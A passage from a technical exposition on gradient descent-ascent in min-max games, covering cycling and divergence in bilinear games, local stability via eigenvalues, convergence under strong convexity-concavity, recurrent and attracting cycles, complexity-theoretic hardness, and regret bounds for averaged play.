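The trainer usually knows neither y*(x) nor ∇Φ(x). Under the PL condition, however, the distance from y to the nearest best reply is at most ‖∇ᵧf‖/μ, so ∇ₓf differs from ∇Φ by at most κ‖∇ᵧf‖. If ‖∇ₓf‖ ≥ 2κ‖∇ᵧf‖, then ‖∇Φ‖ is at least κ‖∇ᵧf‖, and a step of η ≤ 1/L cannot raise Φ. Both norms are available during training, but the test is strict. At κ = 10, the minimiser's gradient has to be at least 20 times as large as the maximiser's, and many steps that fail the test would still lower Φ.

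### A game that spirals outwards: xy

For f(x,y) = xy, the simultaneous updates are x′ = x − ηy and y′ = y + ηx. Squaring both and adding them makes the cross terms −2ηxy and +2ηxy cancel, which leaves

x′² + y′² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²).

So every step takes the pair farther from the saddle point at the origin, whatever the step size. The payoff oscillates in the meantime:

f(x′,y′) = (1 − η²)xy + η(x² − y²)

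Apart from a small η² correction, the payoff rises when |x| exceeds |y| and falls when |y| exceeds |x|. Each step also rotates the point (x, y) around the origin by an angle of arctan η. At η = 0.1 this is 5.7 degrees, so a full turn takes about 63 steps. During that turn, the payoff goes up and down twice, and the point's squared distance from the origin grows by a factor of 1.87. At η = 0.01, a turn takes 628 steps and the squared distance grows by only about 6%.

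Shugart and Altschuler (2025), in *Negative Stepsizes Make Gradient-Descent-Ascent Converge*, write one update as a matrix with determinant 1 + ηₓηᵧ and eigenvalues 1 ± i√(ηₓηᵧ). The update therefore expands whenever both step sizes are positive, even if they are unequal. They note that in the continuous-time limit, where both players move smoothly along their gradients, x² + y² is constant and the pair moves in a circle. The outward drift therefore comes from taking finite steps.

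*On discretisation drift and smoothness regularisation in neural network training* (2023) explains the drift more generally by approximating finite simultaneous steps with a continuous flow on slightly modified losses. In a zero-sum game, the interaction terms in those losses push each player to increase the norm of the other player's gradient. For xy, the maximiser's gradient is x and the minimiser's is y, so the minimiser drifts towards larger |x| and the maximiser towards larger |y|.

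The same game arises in a simple GAN. Gemp and Mahadevan (2018), in *Global Convergence to the Equilibrium of GANs using Variational Inequalities*, analyse a GAN with a linear generator and a quadratic discriminator. With some of the parameters held fixed, the payoff is w(μ − b), where μ is the mean of the real data, b is the mean of the generated data and w is the slope of the discriminator's score. This is xy with x = μ − b and y = w. The generator should settle at b = μ, but simultaneous gradient steps diverge. Gemp and Mahadevan compare the players to someone riding a merry-go-round who wants to reach the centre. The rider has to walk at right angles to the direction of travel, and in a one-player problem such sideways movement would leave the loss unchanged to first order.

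On the earlier square [−1, 1]², the values the players can guarantee are Φ(x) = |x| and ψ(y) = −|y|. A simultaneous gradient step with step size 0.1 moves the players from (0.5, 0) to (0.5, 0.05).

| Measure | Before the step | After the step |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff | 0 | 0.025 |
| Outer value Φ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Guaranteed value of the maximiser ψ | 0 | −0.05 |
| Duality gap | 0.5 | 0.55 |

The maximiser started at y = 0, the best choice it could commit to, and moved to a positive y because that gives a higher payoff when x is 0.5. The minimiser did not move because its gradient was zero. The maximiser's payoff rose by 0.025, but it would now lose 0.05 if the minimiser switched to x = −1.

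The same thing happens throughout the square. Away from the axes, and with small steps, |y| grows when x and y have the same sign. The payoff is then positive, so the maximiser is doing better than v* = 0. When the signs differ, the minimiser is ahead and |x| grows. In this game, then, the player who is ahead worsens its own guarantee, because it is exploiting a mistake that its opponent can correct. *ApproxED* (2023) attributes the cycling to the same cause, because each player has to relearn its reply whenever the other's choice changes sign. On the square, moving x from 0.01 to −0.01 flips the maximiser's best reply from 1 to −1. Shugart and Altschuler point out that the last iterate still does not converge on the bounded square, although it can no longer escape to infinity.

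### A game that converges while Φ rises: xy − y²/2

The one-step inequality does not apply to xy on the square, because the kink in |x| means that Φ is not L-smooth for any L. The earlier game xy − y²/2, with y*(x) = x and Φ(x) = x²/2, has no kink, and L = 1. Ordinary gradient descent on Φ with η = 0.1 would cut x by 10% at every step. The simultaneous updates are instead

x′ = x − ηy
y′ = y + η(x − y)

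The example starts at (1, −1), where the maximiser's parameter has the wrong sign, with η = 0.1. The slope of Φ is x and the gradient error equals the tracking error |y − x|, so the sufficient condition is |y − x| ≤ |x|.

| Step | x | y | Tracking error | Outer value Φ | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | −1.000 | 2.000 | 0.500 | −1.500 |
| 1 | 1.100 | −0.800 | 1.900 | 0.605 | −1.200 |
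| 2 | 1.180 | −0.610 | 1.790 | 0.696 | −0.906 |
| 3 | 1.241 | −0.431 | 1.672 | 0.770 | −0.628 |
| 4 | 1.284 | −0.264 | 1.548 | 0.824 | −0.374 |
| 5 | 1.310 | −0.109 | 1.419 | 0.859 | −0.149 |
| 6 | 1.321 | 0.033 | 1.288 | 0.873 | 0.043 |
| 7 | 1.318 | 0.162 | 1.156 | 0.869 | 0.200 |

Φ rises for six steps, from 0.5 to about 0.87. While y is negative, the minimiser increases x because that lowers the payoff, even though a larger x is worse against a competent opponent. The tracking error first drops below |x| at step 6, and Φ starts to fall on the next step.

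In the first row, the inequality gives an upper bound on the new Φ of 0.5 − 0.05 × 1² + 0.05 × 2² = 0.65, and the true value is 0.605. The difference of 0.045 is exactly the term (η/2)(1 − Lη)‖g‖² that the derivation dropped. In this game, with x positive, Φ does not rise if ηy is between 0 and 2x. The sufficient condition instead requires y to be between 0 and 2x. The two conditions are the same at η = 1, the largest step size the inequality covers. At η = 0.1 the sufficient condition is stricter than necessary, because y can be as large as 20x without Φ rising. The lower limit of 0 is exact at every step size, because a negative y always increases x and therefore Φ.

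Reducing η to 0.01 makes the rise last about 60 steps instead of six, but Φ still peaks at about 0.82. Starting the maximiser at its best reply only delays the rise. From (1, 1) with η = 0.1, Φ falls for twelve steps, but y is still 0.55 when x has just crossed zero, so the minimiser keeps moving in the same direction and Φ rises at step 13.

Even so, play converges to the saddle point at (0, 0). The update matrix has eigenvalues 0.95 ± 0.087i, whose squared modulus is 0.91, so in the long run the distance to the saddle point shrinks by about 4.6% per step. For a general step size η, the squared modulus is 1 − η + η², compared with 1 + η² in the game xy. The −η comes from the curvature in y, and it outweighs the η² from the finite steps whenever η is below 1. Because the path still rotates, Φ rises again after its first peak, from almost zero at step 29 to 0.034 at step 41. Stopping at the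 first rise in Φ would therefore have ended a run that was going to converge.

That trainer would have seen a different trend by measuring the distance to the saddle point. The distance fell from 1.41 to 1.31 over the first four steps, while Φ was rising, then rose slightly to 1.33 by step 8, while Φ was falling.

A step that moves away from the solution can be a deliberate part of a method that converges. Shugart and Altschuler make GDA converge on xy by giving one player a positive step size and the other a negative one, then swapping the signs. With step sizes of magnitude 0.1, the first step moves (1, −1) to (1.1, −1.1) and the second moves it to (0.99, −0.99). Each pair of steps reduces the distance to the solution (0, 0) by 1%, although the first step here increases it by 10%.

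### Why following one's own gradient is not enough

It may seem that both players ought to gain, since each moves in the direction that improves its own result fastest. Part of this is true. With y fixed, f is an ordinary loss in x, and for η ≤ 1/ℓ the descent lemma gives

f(x′, y) ≤ f(x, y) − (η/2)‖∇ₓf(x,y)‖².

The maximiser likewise gains at least (η/2)‖∇ᵧf(x,y)‖² at (x, y′). But play moves to (x′, y′), not to (x′, y) or (x, y′). In the game xy at (1, 0.5), with η = 0.1, the payoff is 0.5. The minimiser's move alone would lower it to 0.475, and the maximiser's alone would raise it to 0.6. Together they raise it to 0.57. The minimiser therefore ends the step worse off than it began, although the payoff would have risen to 0.6 if it had stayed put.

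Each player therefore gains only against the opponent's old position. *Minimax Optimization with Smooth Algorithmic Adversaries* (2021) describes simultaneous gradient descent as the simplest kind of opponent modelling, in which every player assumes that the others will not move. Schäfer and Anandkumar (2019), in *Competitive Gradient Descent*, compare the result to an endless game of rock-paper-scissors in which both players keep answering the previous throw. The assumption is reasonable for players with little information, such as the agents in *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* (2019), who know neither the payoff matrix nor the opponent's strategy and can learn only from the last round. It is harder to defend when one trainer runs both players and could compute how each move will affect the other.

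Schäfer and Anandkumar locate the mistake in the approximation behind a gradient step. A single player's gradient step minimises a linear model of its loss plus a penalty on the distance moved:

x′ = argmin over w of ⟨∇g(x), w − x⟩ + ‖w − x‖²/(2η)

GDA gives each player a model that is linear in x and y together. Such a model has no term containing both variables, so it cannot represent how one player's move changes the value of the other's move. The simplest approximation that can is bilinear, with a term in the product of the two moves.

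The descent lemma assumes a fixed loss, but the minimiser's loss changes whenever y does. The minimiser takes a step that lowers f(·, yₜ), and its next gradient is of a different function, f(·, yₜ₊₁). The decreases from successive steps therefore don't telescope, because the loss at the end of one step is not the loss at the start of the next. The argument that gradient descent cannot cycle fails for the same reason. The minimiser can improve at every step and still return to an old x, because each step improves a different loss.

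The descent lemma would still apply if the two players were together descending some third function. But Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues (2019) point out in *Differentiable Game Mechanics* that the joint gradient field of a game is in general not the gradient of any single function. For a zero-sum game on the whole space with a twice continuously differentiable payoff f, the field F = (∇ₓf, −∇ᵧf) is a gradient exactly when its matrix of derivatives is symmetric. One off-diagonal block of that matrix contains the mixed second derivatives of f, and the other contains the same numbers with the opposite sign. The matrix is therefore symmetric only if every mixed derivative is zero, which means that f(x,y) = a(x) + b(y) for some functions a and b. In that case both players descend a(x) − b(y), but they are not really playing a game, since neither one's move affects the other's gradient. The payoff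 xy is at the opposite extreme, because its only nonzero second derivatives are the mixed ones.

In zero-sum games, Φ and the duality gap measure progress, so Letcher and colleagues' conclusion that progress cannot be measured without a single objective is too strong for these games. However, simultaneous steps need not decrease either measure. Schäfer and Anandkumar describe how this makes step sizes harder to choose. A single player can tell from its loss whether its step size is too large, but in a game the trainer has no such signal and has to find a workable step size by trial and error.

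## What non-monotone play does in the long run

Improvement is not monotone in either game above, yet simultaneous play spirals away from the saddle point of xy and converges to the saddle point of xy − y²/2. A trainer can therefore infer little about where play will end up from a rise in the payoff or in Φ. Near a stationary pair, the second derivatives of f usually determine whether play converges to the pair or moves away from it.

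### The eigenvalue test

Let z* be a stationary pair and suppose both players use step size η. Near z* the gradients are almost linear, so one simultaneous step approximately multiplies the displacement z − z* by I + ηH, the Jacobian of the joint update at z*. The rows of H are (−fₓₓ, −fₓᵧ) and (fᵧₓ, fᵧᵧ), with the second derivatives of f evaluated at z*.

Take an eigenvalue λ = a + bi of H. If the players move continuously, the matching part of the displacement evolves as e^(λt): its size changes like e^(at) while it rotates at speed b. If they take finite steps, each step multiplies it by 1 + ηλ, and

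|1 + ηλ|² = 1 + 2ηa + η²(a² + b²).

Continuous play that starts close enough to z* converges to it if every eigenvalue a + bi of the Jacobian at z* has a negative real part. Play with a finite step size η also needs η < 2|a|/(a² + b²) for every eigenvalue. If any eigenvalue has a positive real part, both kinds of play drift away from z* from almost every nearby starting point.

When an eigenvalue is purely imaginary, a = 0. The continuous displacement then keeps its size and circles, while a finite step multiplies its size by √(1 + η²b²), which is above 1 for every η. The geometry is simple. A finite step follows the tangent to the circle, and every other point on a tangent lies outside the circle. Rotation is free in continuous time, but in finite steps it costs η²b², and the decay 2ηa has to cover that cost. (The verdict for continuous time is exact only when f is quadratic. Otherwise,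 with a = 0, higher-order terms decide whether play drifts in or out.)

| Payoff | Eigenvalues of H at (0, 0) | Continuous play | Finite steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| xy | ±i | Circles | Spirals out for every η |
| xy − y²/2 | −0.5 ± 0.87i | Spirals in | Spirals in if η < 1 |
| 0.05x² + xy − 0.05y² | −0.1 ± i | Spirals in | Spirals in if η < 0.198 |
| −x²/8 + 0.6xy − y²/2 | −0.2 and −0.55 | Converges without rotating | Converges if η < 3.6 |

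With one parameter per player there is a shortcut: continuous play converges locally if fᵧᵧ < fₓₓ and fₓᵧ² > fₓₓfᵧᵧ.

### Strong convexity-concavity shrinks the distance

The eigenvalue test covers only a neighbourhood of z*. A global guarantee is available if f is μ-strongly convex in x and μ-strongly concave in y. Write F = (∇ₓf, −∇ᵧf) as before, so that both players move along −F. Applying strong convexity between x and x*, and strong concavity between y and y*, gives

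⟨F(z), z − z*⟩ ≥ f(x, y*) − f(x*, y) + (μ/2)‖z − z*‖².

The payoff f(x,y) at the current pair has cancelled, which is welcome, since it was the quantity with no preferred direction. At a saddle point, f(x, y*) exceeds v* by at least (μ/2)‖x − x*‖² and f(x*, y) falls short of v* by at least (μ/2)‖y − y*‖². The right-hand side is therefore at least μ‖z − z*‖². Mourrat (2026), in *PL Conditions Do Not Guarantee Convergence of Gradient Descent-Ascent Dynamics*, recalls the identity that finishes the argument in continuous time:

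½ · d/dt ‖z − z*‖² = −⟨F(z), z − z*⟩ ≤ −μ‖z − z*‖².

The distance to the saddle point therefore shrinks at least as fast as e^(−μt) from any starting point. For a quadratic payoff, the interaction term cancels from the inner product, as it did for xy, leaving only each player's own curvature, which pulls play toward the saddle point.

Finite steps add η²‖F(z)‖² to the squared distance. If f is ℓ-smooth, this gives

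‖z′ − z*‖² ≤ (1 − 2ημ + η²ℓ²)‖z − z*‖².

The distance shrinks at every step if η < 2μ/ℓ², which is κ times smaller than the limit of 2/ℓ for a lone player. The bound is smallest at η = μ/ℓ², where each step multiplies the squared distance by at most 1 − 1/κ².

In the third game of the table, μ = 0.1 and κ is about 10. A step size of 0.1 cuts the squared distance by about 1% per step, while a step size of 0.3 raises it by about 3%, so play diverges even though the game is strongly convex-concave. Φ can rise even while the distance shrinks, as it did in the first steps of xy − y²/2.

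### The points play can converge to

Without convexity there may be many stationary pairs, which the eigenvalue test classifies as stable or unstable. Daskalakis and Panageas (2018) prove in *The Limit Points of (Optimistic) Gradient Descent in Min-Max Optimization* that, for η < 1/ℓ, the starting points from which simultaneous GDA converges to an unstable pair have measure zero. A starting point drawn from any continuous distribution therefore leads to an unstable pair with probability zero. Near an unstable pair, the points that do not drift away lie on a lower-dimensional surface, which has measure zero. The condition η < 1/ℓ makes the update locally invertible, so the earlier points that lead onto that surface also have measure zero.

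If no eigenvalue of H has real part zero, every local saddle point, which they call a local min-max point, is stable for small enough steps. The condition is needed because in the game xy, H has eigenvalues ±i at the saddle point, which is unstable at every step size.

The converse is false. In their example, the last game in the table, play converges to (0, 0) even though the minimiser is at the maximum of −x²/8 and would gain by moving alone. As in the earlier game −x² + 5xy − y², (0, 0) is still a global minimax point but not a saddle point.

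That excuse no longer holds if the players swap roles. The payoff becomes x²/2 − 0.6xy + y²/8, and the eigenvalues stay the same, so play still converges to (0, 0). But the maximiser is now at the minimum of y²/8, and against x = 0 it could make the payoff arbitrarily large. Simultaneous play with equal step sizes treats the two players symmetrically, so whether it converges does not depend on which player was supposed to commit first. A trainer who sees it converge still has to check that the maximiser is at a maximum.

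The result on unstable pairs does not establish whether play converges. Daskalakis and Panageas ran simultaneous GDA from 10,000 random starts in a ten-variable game built to have a local saddle point at the origin, and 79.3% of the runs reached that point.

### Recurrence in games with hidden bilinear structure

*Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent* (Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Piliouras, 2019) studies bilinear games that the players control only through nonlinear functions of their parameters. The motivation is GANs, in which the networks compete through their outputs but training adjusts their weights. Most of the analysis is in continuous time.

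In the simplest case each player has two actions. The minimiser's parameters x set the probability p(x) of its first action, and the maximiser's parameters y set q(y). If the hidden game has a single equilibrium (p*, q*) with both probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, the payoff is

f(x,y) = v* + c(p(x) − p*)(q(y) − q*)

for some nonzero constant c. The minimiser's gradient is c(q − q*)∇p(x). However many parameters it has, it can therefore only move forwards or backwards along one curve, the path that gradient ascent on p would trace from its starting point. The opponent determines the speed and the direction. The same is true of the maximiser, so two numbers, p and q, describe the whole state of play.

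Flokas and colleagues find a quantity that this motion conserves. Suppose the hidden game is matching pennies and each probability is a sigmoid function of one parameter, p(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The conserved quantity then amounts to

1/(p(1 − p)) + 1/(q(1 − q)).

The sum 1/(p(1 − p)) + 1/(q(1 − q)) stays constant during play. At the starting point p = 0.8 and q = 0.5, it equals 6.25 + 4 = 10.25. When p reaches 0.5, the first term is 4, so the second must be 6.25, which means q is 0.8 or 0.2. Both probabilities swing between 0.2 and 0.8 forever.

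The theorem covers every "safe" start, where neither player begins at a stationary point of its own probability function and each can reach its equilibrium probability along its curve. Play from any such start is periodic and reaches the equilibrium only if it starts there, but the time averages of p, q and the payoff converge to their equilibrium values. Averaging the parameters instead of the probabilities need not give the same result.

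With more actions, as in rock-paper-scissors, play need not repeat exactly, but it is Poincaré recurrent, meaning that from almost every start it returns arbitrarily close to where it began, infinitely often. Flokas and colleagues prove this for sigmoids when a separate block of parameters controls the weight on each action and the equilibrium uses every action. After a change of variables, the flow preserves volume and a conserved quantity keeps it bounded. Because it preserves volume, the flow cannot shrink a region of starting points to a single solution. With finite steps, the quantity conserved by the flow never decreases in these sigmoid games, so play from a safe start away from the equilibrium still cannot converge to it.

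Unsafe starts can also fail by converging to the wrong point. Let c be positive and suppose p(x) has a local maximum below p*. While the minimiser is there, the maximiser gains by lowering q, and it may get stuck at a local minimum of q below q*. With q that low, the minimiser would gain by raising p, but it is already at a local maximum. Both gradients are then zero, although neither probability is at its equilibrium value. Flokas and colleagues show that for suitable p and q, a set of starts with positive measure ends at such a pair, both in continuous time and in finite steps with a suitable learning rate. This happens because each network has bad local optima of its own.

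### A cycle that attracts

The cycles so far form continuous families, with a different orbit for each start. One might hope that such fragile behaviour disappears when the game changes slightly. Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher (2020), in *The Limits of Min-Max Optimization Algorithms*, show that a slight change can make things worse. They take

f(x,y) = xy + ε(y²/2 − y⁴/4)

with a small positive ε. In continuous time, half the squared distance from the origin changes at the rate ε(y² − y⁴). On small circles y² exceeds y⁴, so play moves outwards. On large ones y⁴ wins on average and play moves inwards. Around a circle of radius r, y² averages r²/2 and y⁴ averages 3r⁴/8, and these balance at r² = 4/3. For small enough ε there is a cycle close to this circle, with radius about 1.15, and it draws in play from both sides.

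The game's only stationary pair is the origin, which is unstable and not on the cycle. Play avoids the origin, as Daskalakis and Panageas would predict, but then orbits it forever. The game has no saddle point that play could have found instead, because at the origin y is at a local minimum of the payoff. It does have a best x to commit to, x = 0, where Φ is only ε/4, but play keeps carrying x out to about ±1.15, where Φ is above 1.15.

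Hsieh and colleagues prove that play that starts near an attracting cycle converges to it with any chosen probability below 1 if the step sizes are small enough. The theorem allows noisy gradients and requires step sizes that shrink towards zero at a suitable rate. It covers simultaneous play, alternating play and schemes with a fixed number of steps per player, such as one step for one player and five for the other. The theorem also covers several modified updates that converge on the game xy, so success on xy is weak evidence that a method will work on games close to it.

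For constant step sizes they offer only simulations, in which play also settled around the cycle. A rough averaging calculation suggests why. A constant step size η adds outward drift, so the inward and outward drifts balance at a radius r with r² ≈ (4/3)(1 + η/ε). With η = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, values they simulated, the radius would grow only from 1.15 to 1.21.

In simulations of another game, a stable stationary pair lies inside an unstable cycle, and play that starts outside that cycle goes to a larger, attracting one. Hsieh and colleagues leave open whether such cycles occur in large-scale training, and they do not claim that they are the main reason GAN training fails.

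### Mourrat's game: one saddle point, and still a cycle

These failures need not come from missing saddle points or bad local optima. The Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) condition excludes bad local optima because it makes each player's stationary points best replies. A two-sided PL condition imposes this on the minimiser for every y and on the maximiser for every x, with one constant throughout. Any stationary pair in such a game is therefore a saddle point.

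Mourrat constructs an infinitely differentiable payoff on the square [−1, 1]² that satisfies the two-sided PL condition and has exactly one stationary pair, at the origin. Yet when both players follow continuous-time gradient play at equal speeds, their path is periodic from every starting point in some open set.

In the construction, the level curves of f are chosen first and their values later. The gradient is perpendicular to the level curve, and flipping the sign of its x-component gives the direction of play. The level curves therefore determine the path of play, and the values affect only its speed.

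Close to the origin, the payoff is (γ/2)x² + xy − (γ/2)y² with γ ≈ 0.253. This is strongly convex-concave, so play that starts there spirals in. Farther out, Mourrat gradually bends the level curves until play conserves

E(x,y) = 3x⁴ + 4x³y + 6x²y² − 4xy³ + 3y⁴.

The curves on which E is constant enclose the origin and are shaped like squares with rounded corners, rotated by 22.5 degrees. Play that starts on one of the larger curves stays on it and never stops, because the curve contains no stationary pair.

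The game also satisfies the PL condition in each player's variable separately. Mourrat proves that a non-constant function on a closed interval satisfies the condition exactly when its second derivative is positive wherever its slope is zero. For each fixed y, the slope in x is zero only at the single point where y = −γx, and the payoff curves upwards in x there. For each fixed x, the maximiser's slope is zero only where x = γy, and the payoff curves downwards in y there. But satisfying the condition for each player separately does not make the joint field F monotone, which is the property that made the distance shrink above.

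Requiring strong convexity in x does not rule out cycling. Mourrat replaces f by e^(βf)/β for a large constant β. The level curves stay the same, and play follows the same paths at a different speed. The second derivative in x becomes (fₓₓ + βfₓ²)e^(βf), which is positive everywhere once β is large enough. The new game is strongly convex in x and PL in y, and it cycles from the same starting points.

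Under the two-sided PL condition, play still converges if it starts close enough to the saddle point, as the eigenvalue test confirms. Methods that move one player sufficiently faster than the other have also been proved to converge under this condition, so the counterexample concerns play at equal speeds.

Mourrat's theorem is also limited to continuous time. Mourrat expects the result to carry over to finite steps but leaves the proof to future work. Where play conserves E, a simultaneous step is tangent to a level curve of E, and because E is convex, such a step cannot lower it. Finite steps therefore cannot move play inwards to the saddle point from there. They may, however, move it outwards, off the square on which the PL condition holds, so a proof would still have to show that play stays within bounds. Mourrat suggests altering the example so that its cycle attracts nearby play, as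 the cycle found by Hsieh and colleagues does.

### Could a cleverer potential always exist?

Play that lowers some function at every step cannot cycle, so each of these cycles rules out a potential function for simultaneous play in that game. A different update rule might still have a potential function, perhaps one much less obvious than Φ or the duality gap. Complexity theory offers evidence about all efficient rules.

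The task is to find an approximately stationary pair, meaning one at which neither player can gain more than ε, to first order, without leaving its choice set. For smooth f on a convex compact set such a pair always exists, so the difficulty is only in finding it. Complexity theorists sort problems of this kind by the argument that guarantees a solution:

- PLS contains the problems in which an efficiently computable rule keeps improving an efficiently computable potential. A solution exists because improvement on a finite set has to stop.
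- PPAD contains the problems that amount to following a path through an exponentially large graph in which each node has at most one predecessor and one successor. A path with a known start must have another end. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a general two-player game is as hard as any problem in PPAD.
- CLS is exactly the overlap of the two. Finding a stationary point of a one-player loss on a box is as hard as any problem in CLS, and the loss itself is the potential.

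Suppose an efficient update rule had an efficiently computable potential that decreased at every pair except the approximately stationary ones. After rounding to a fine grid, finding an approximately stationary pair would then be a problem in PLS. If this problem is also PPAD-hard, meaning that every problem in PPAD translates efficiently into it, then all of PPAD would lie inside PLS. Nobody has proved that impossible, but it would mean that path-following problems with no apparent potential, such as finding Nash equilibria, could all be recast as local search on one.

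The proof of PPAD-hardness depends heavily on the constraints. *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2020) proved that the task lies in PPAD and is PPAD-hard under joint constraints, where the moves open to one player depend on the other's position. It also proved that, under joint constraints, the number of queries any algorithm needs to f and its gradient is exponential in 1/ε or in the dimension d. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024) strengthened the hardness result by proving that the task is PPAD-hard even for a bilinear payoff when the two players have different constraints of this kind.

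We can conclude little from such results about ordinary training, in which neither player restricts the other's parameters. The 2020 query bound applies even to payoffs that are concave in y, but polynomially many queries are enough for those payoffs when each player has its own separate choice set. Much of the difficulty therefore comes from the joint constraints.

The constraints linking x and y were hard to remove because the game is zero-sum. A standard way to prove that equilibria are hard to find is to make one player imitate the other, but in a zero-sum game, if one player gains by staying close, the other gains by moving away. Earlier proofs avoided this problem by using the constraints to force x and y together.

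*The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Bernasconi and Castiglioni, 2026) proves that finding an approximately stationary pair is PPAD-hard when each player can choose any point in [0, 1]ᵈ, whatever the other chooses. The payoff used in the proof encodes a circuit, and the size of the gap between paired x and y variables represents each circuit value. Parts of this encoding can fail only if x and y are close together, and in that case the pair solves a second PPAD-hard problem that the payoff also encodes. Any approximately stationary pair therefore solves one of the two hard problems.

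Bernasconi and Castiglioni conclude that gradient descent-ascent, unlike gradient descent, is a pure fixed-point problem without a potential function. This conclusion depends on the assumption that PPAD is not contained in PLS, and it covers only potentials that are efficient to compute and work for every smooth payoff. Restricted classes of games can still have a potential. In strongly convex-concave games, for example, the distance to the saddle point is one.

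*Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) later proved a lower bound without this assumption, for the same separate choice sets. On some payoffs, any algorithm needs a number of queries exponential in d, even when 1/ε grows only polynomially with d. The bound holds however much computation the algorithm does between queries.

Suppose an update rule uses polynomially many queries per step and lowers some potential by at least δ whenever the current pair is not approximately stationary. If the potential can vary by at most B, the rule finishes within B/δ steps. By the query bound, B/δ must then be exponentially large on some payoffs, whether or not anyone can compute the potential. For a lone player, the descent lemma guarantees a decrease of (η/2)ε² whenever the gradient norm exceeds ε. For general min-max problems, no rule of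 this kind can guarantee decreases of comparable size in any potential.

These hard payoffs need many variables, whereas the cycles found by Hsieh and colleagues and by Mourrat appear with only one variable per player. For that case, *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues, 2026) shows that finding an approximate fixed point of the GDA update on the square [0, 1]² is CLS-hard. It also proves that any deterministic algorithm needs on the order of 1/√ε queries in the worst case, so two more decimal digits of accuracy can require ten times as many queries.

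The problem is easier on the square than in high dimensions, since a grid search needs about 1/ε² evaluations, which is slow but not exponential in 1/ε. CLS-hardness makes it unlikely that any algorithm runs in time polynomial in the number of digits of accuracy. Because CLS lies inside PLS, this hardness is compatible with a potential. The cycles show that simultaneous play on the square has no potential, but the result of Kalavasis and colleagues leaves open whether some other efficient rule has one there.

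## Guarantees for the average of play in convex-concave games

Simultaneous GDA on f(x,y) = xy does not converge, even on the bounded square [−1, 1]², but the average of the points it visits approaches the saddle point. A similar guarantee holds for every convex-concave game with bounded choice sets and bounded gradients. The proof bounds each player's regret and does not require improvement at any step.

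### Regret

A player's regret after T rounds compares its total payoff with what it would have got from the best single choice against the same moves by the opponent:

Rₓ = Σ f(xₜ,yₜ) − min_x Σ f(x,yₜ)
Rᵧ = max_y Σ f(xₜ,y) − Σ f(xₜ,yₜ)

Regret is a demanding standard because the player can identify that choice only in hindsight, but it is achievable because the choice has to stay fixed for all T rounds. Suppose the payoff is xy and the maximiser alternates between y = 1 and y = −1. A minimiser that always plays x = 0 has no regret after an even number of rounds, because every fixed x gives a total of 0. With perfect foresight it could have gained 1 in every round.

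Orabona (2019), in *Online Learning*, calls an algorithm no-regret if its regret against every fixed choice grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, so its regret per round goes to zero.

### From regret to the duality gap

Let D be the diameter of the joint choice set, meaning the largest distance between any two pairs (x,y), and let G be an upper bound on the norm of the joint field F = (∇ₓf, −∇ᵧf). Projected simultaneous GDA takes the usual step and then, if the step has left the choice set, moves to the nearest point in it. With z = (x,y) and P for this projection,

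zₜ₊₁ = P(zₜ − ηF(zₜ)).

Pick any fixed pair z in the choice set for comparison. Projecting onto a convex set never increases the distance to a point of that set, so

‖zₜ₊₁ − z‖² ≤ ‖zₜ − z‖² − 2η⟨F(zₜ), zₜ − z⟩ + η²G².

Solving for the inner product and adding up T steps makes the intermediate distances cancel. The first squared distance is at most D², and the last can only help:

Σ⟨F(zₜ), zₜ − z⟩ ≤ D²/(2η) + ηG²T/2

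The one-player proof telescoped the loss, which had to fall at every step. Here we telescope the distance to a comparison point instead, and this distance may rise or fall at any step. Chen (2019) points out in *Subgradient methods* that this part of the proof does not use the convexity or concavity of f.

The next part does. A convex function lies above its tangents and a concave one lies below them, so

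f(xₜ,yₜ) − f(x,yₜ) ≤ ⟨∇ₓf(xₜ,yₜ), xₜ − x⟩
f(xₜ,y) − f(xₜ,yₜ) ≤ ⟨∇ᵧf(xₜ,yₜ), y − yₜ⟩

The right-hand sides add up to ⟨F(zₜ), zₜ − z⟩. Summing over all rounds, and taking x and y to be the best fixed choices in hindsight, gives

Rₓ + Rᵧ ≤ D²/(2η) + ηG²T/2.

Convexity and concavity enter once more when we replace the individual points by their averages x̄ and ȳ. For every x and y,

f(x̄,y) ≤ (1/T) Σ f(xₜ,y) and f(x,ȳ) ≥ (1/T) Σ f(x,yₜ).

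Subtracting the second inequality from the first, with the worst y for x̄ and the worst x for ȳ, bounds the duality gap of the average:

Φ(x̄) − ψ(ȳ) ≤ (Rₓ + Rᵧ)/T ≤ D²/(2ηT) + ηG²/2

The first term on the right is the error from starting in the wrong place, and the second is the error from taking finite steps. The two terms are equal when η = D/(G√T), which gives a bound of DG/√T. One more decimal digit of accuracy therefore takes 100 times as many steps. If the step size does not depend on T, the term ηG²/2 remains however long the run is. Chen's version lets the step size change during the run and weights each point in the average by its step size.

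Orabona shows that the inequality between the gap and the regrets holds for any two learning algorithms, since gradient steps are needed only to bound the regrets. For example, if the maximiser plays its best reply in every round, its regret is at most zero and only Rₓ remains in the bound.

The derivation also does not require a saddle point to exist. The min-max value is at most Φ(x̄) and the max-min value is at least ψ(ȳ), so the two values differ by at most DG/√T. Since this holds for every T, they are equal. This proves the minimax theorem for continuous convex-concave payoffs with bounded gradients on compact convex sets.

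### The average payoff

The same regrets show that the payoff, averaged over time, approaches v*. By the definition of Rₓ, the average payoff equals Rₓ/T plus the lowest average payoff that a fixed x could have achieved. That lowest average is at most ψ(ȳ), which is at most v*. The same argument for the maximiser gives a lower bound, so

v* − Rᵧ/T ≤ (1/T) Σ f(xₜ,yₜ) ≤ v* + Rₓ/T.

Applying the derivation to each player separately shows that each player's regret satisfies the bound we derived for the sum of the two regrets. With the best constant step size, the average payoff is therefore within DG/√T of v*.

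The running mean of a jagged payoff curve therefore estimates v*, but the curve does not show that the current pair is a good one. The upper bound holds whatever the maximiser does, so it is also useful to the minimiser alone. A minimiser with low regret has an average loss little more than v* even against the strongest opponent, and its loss may be much lower against a weak one.

### The bound on the square

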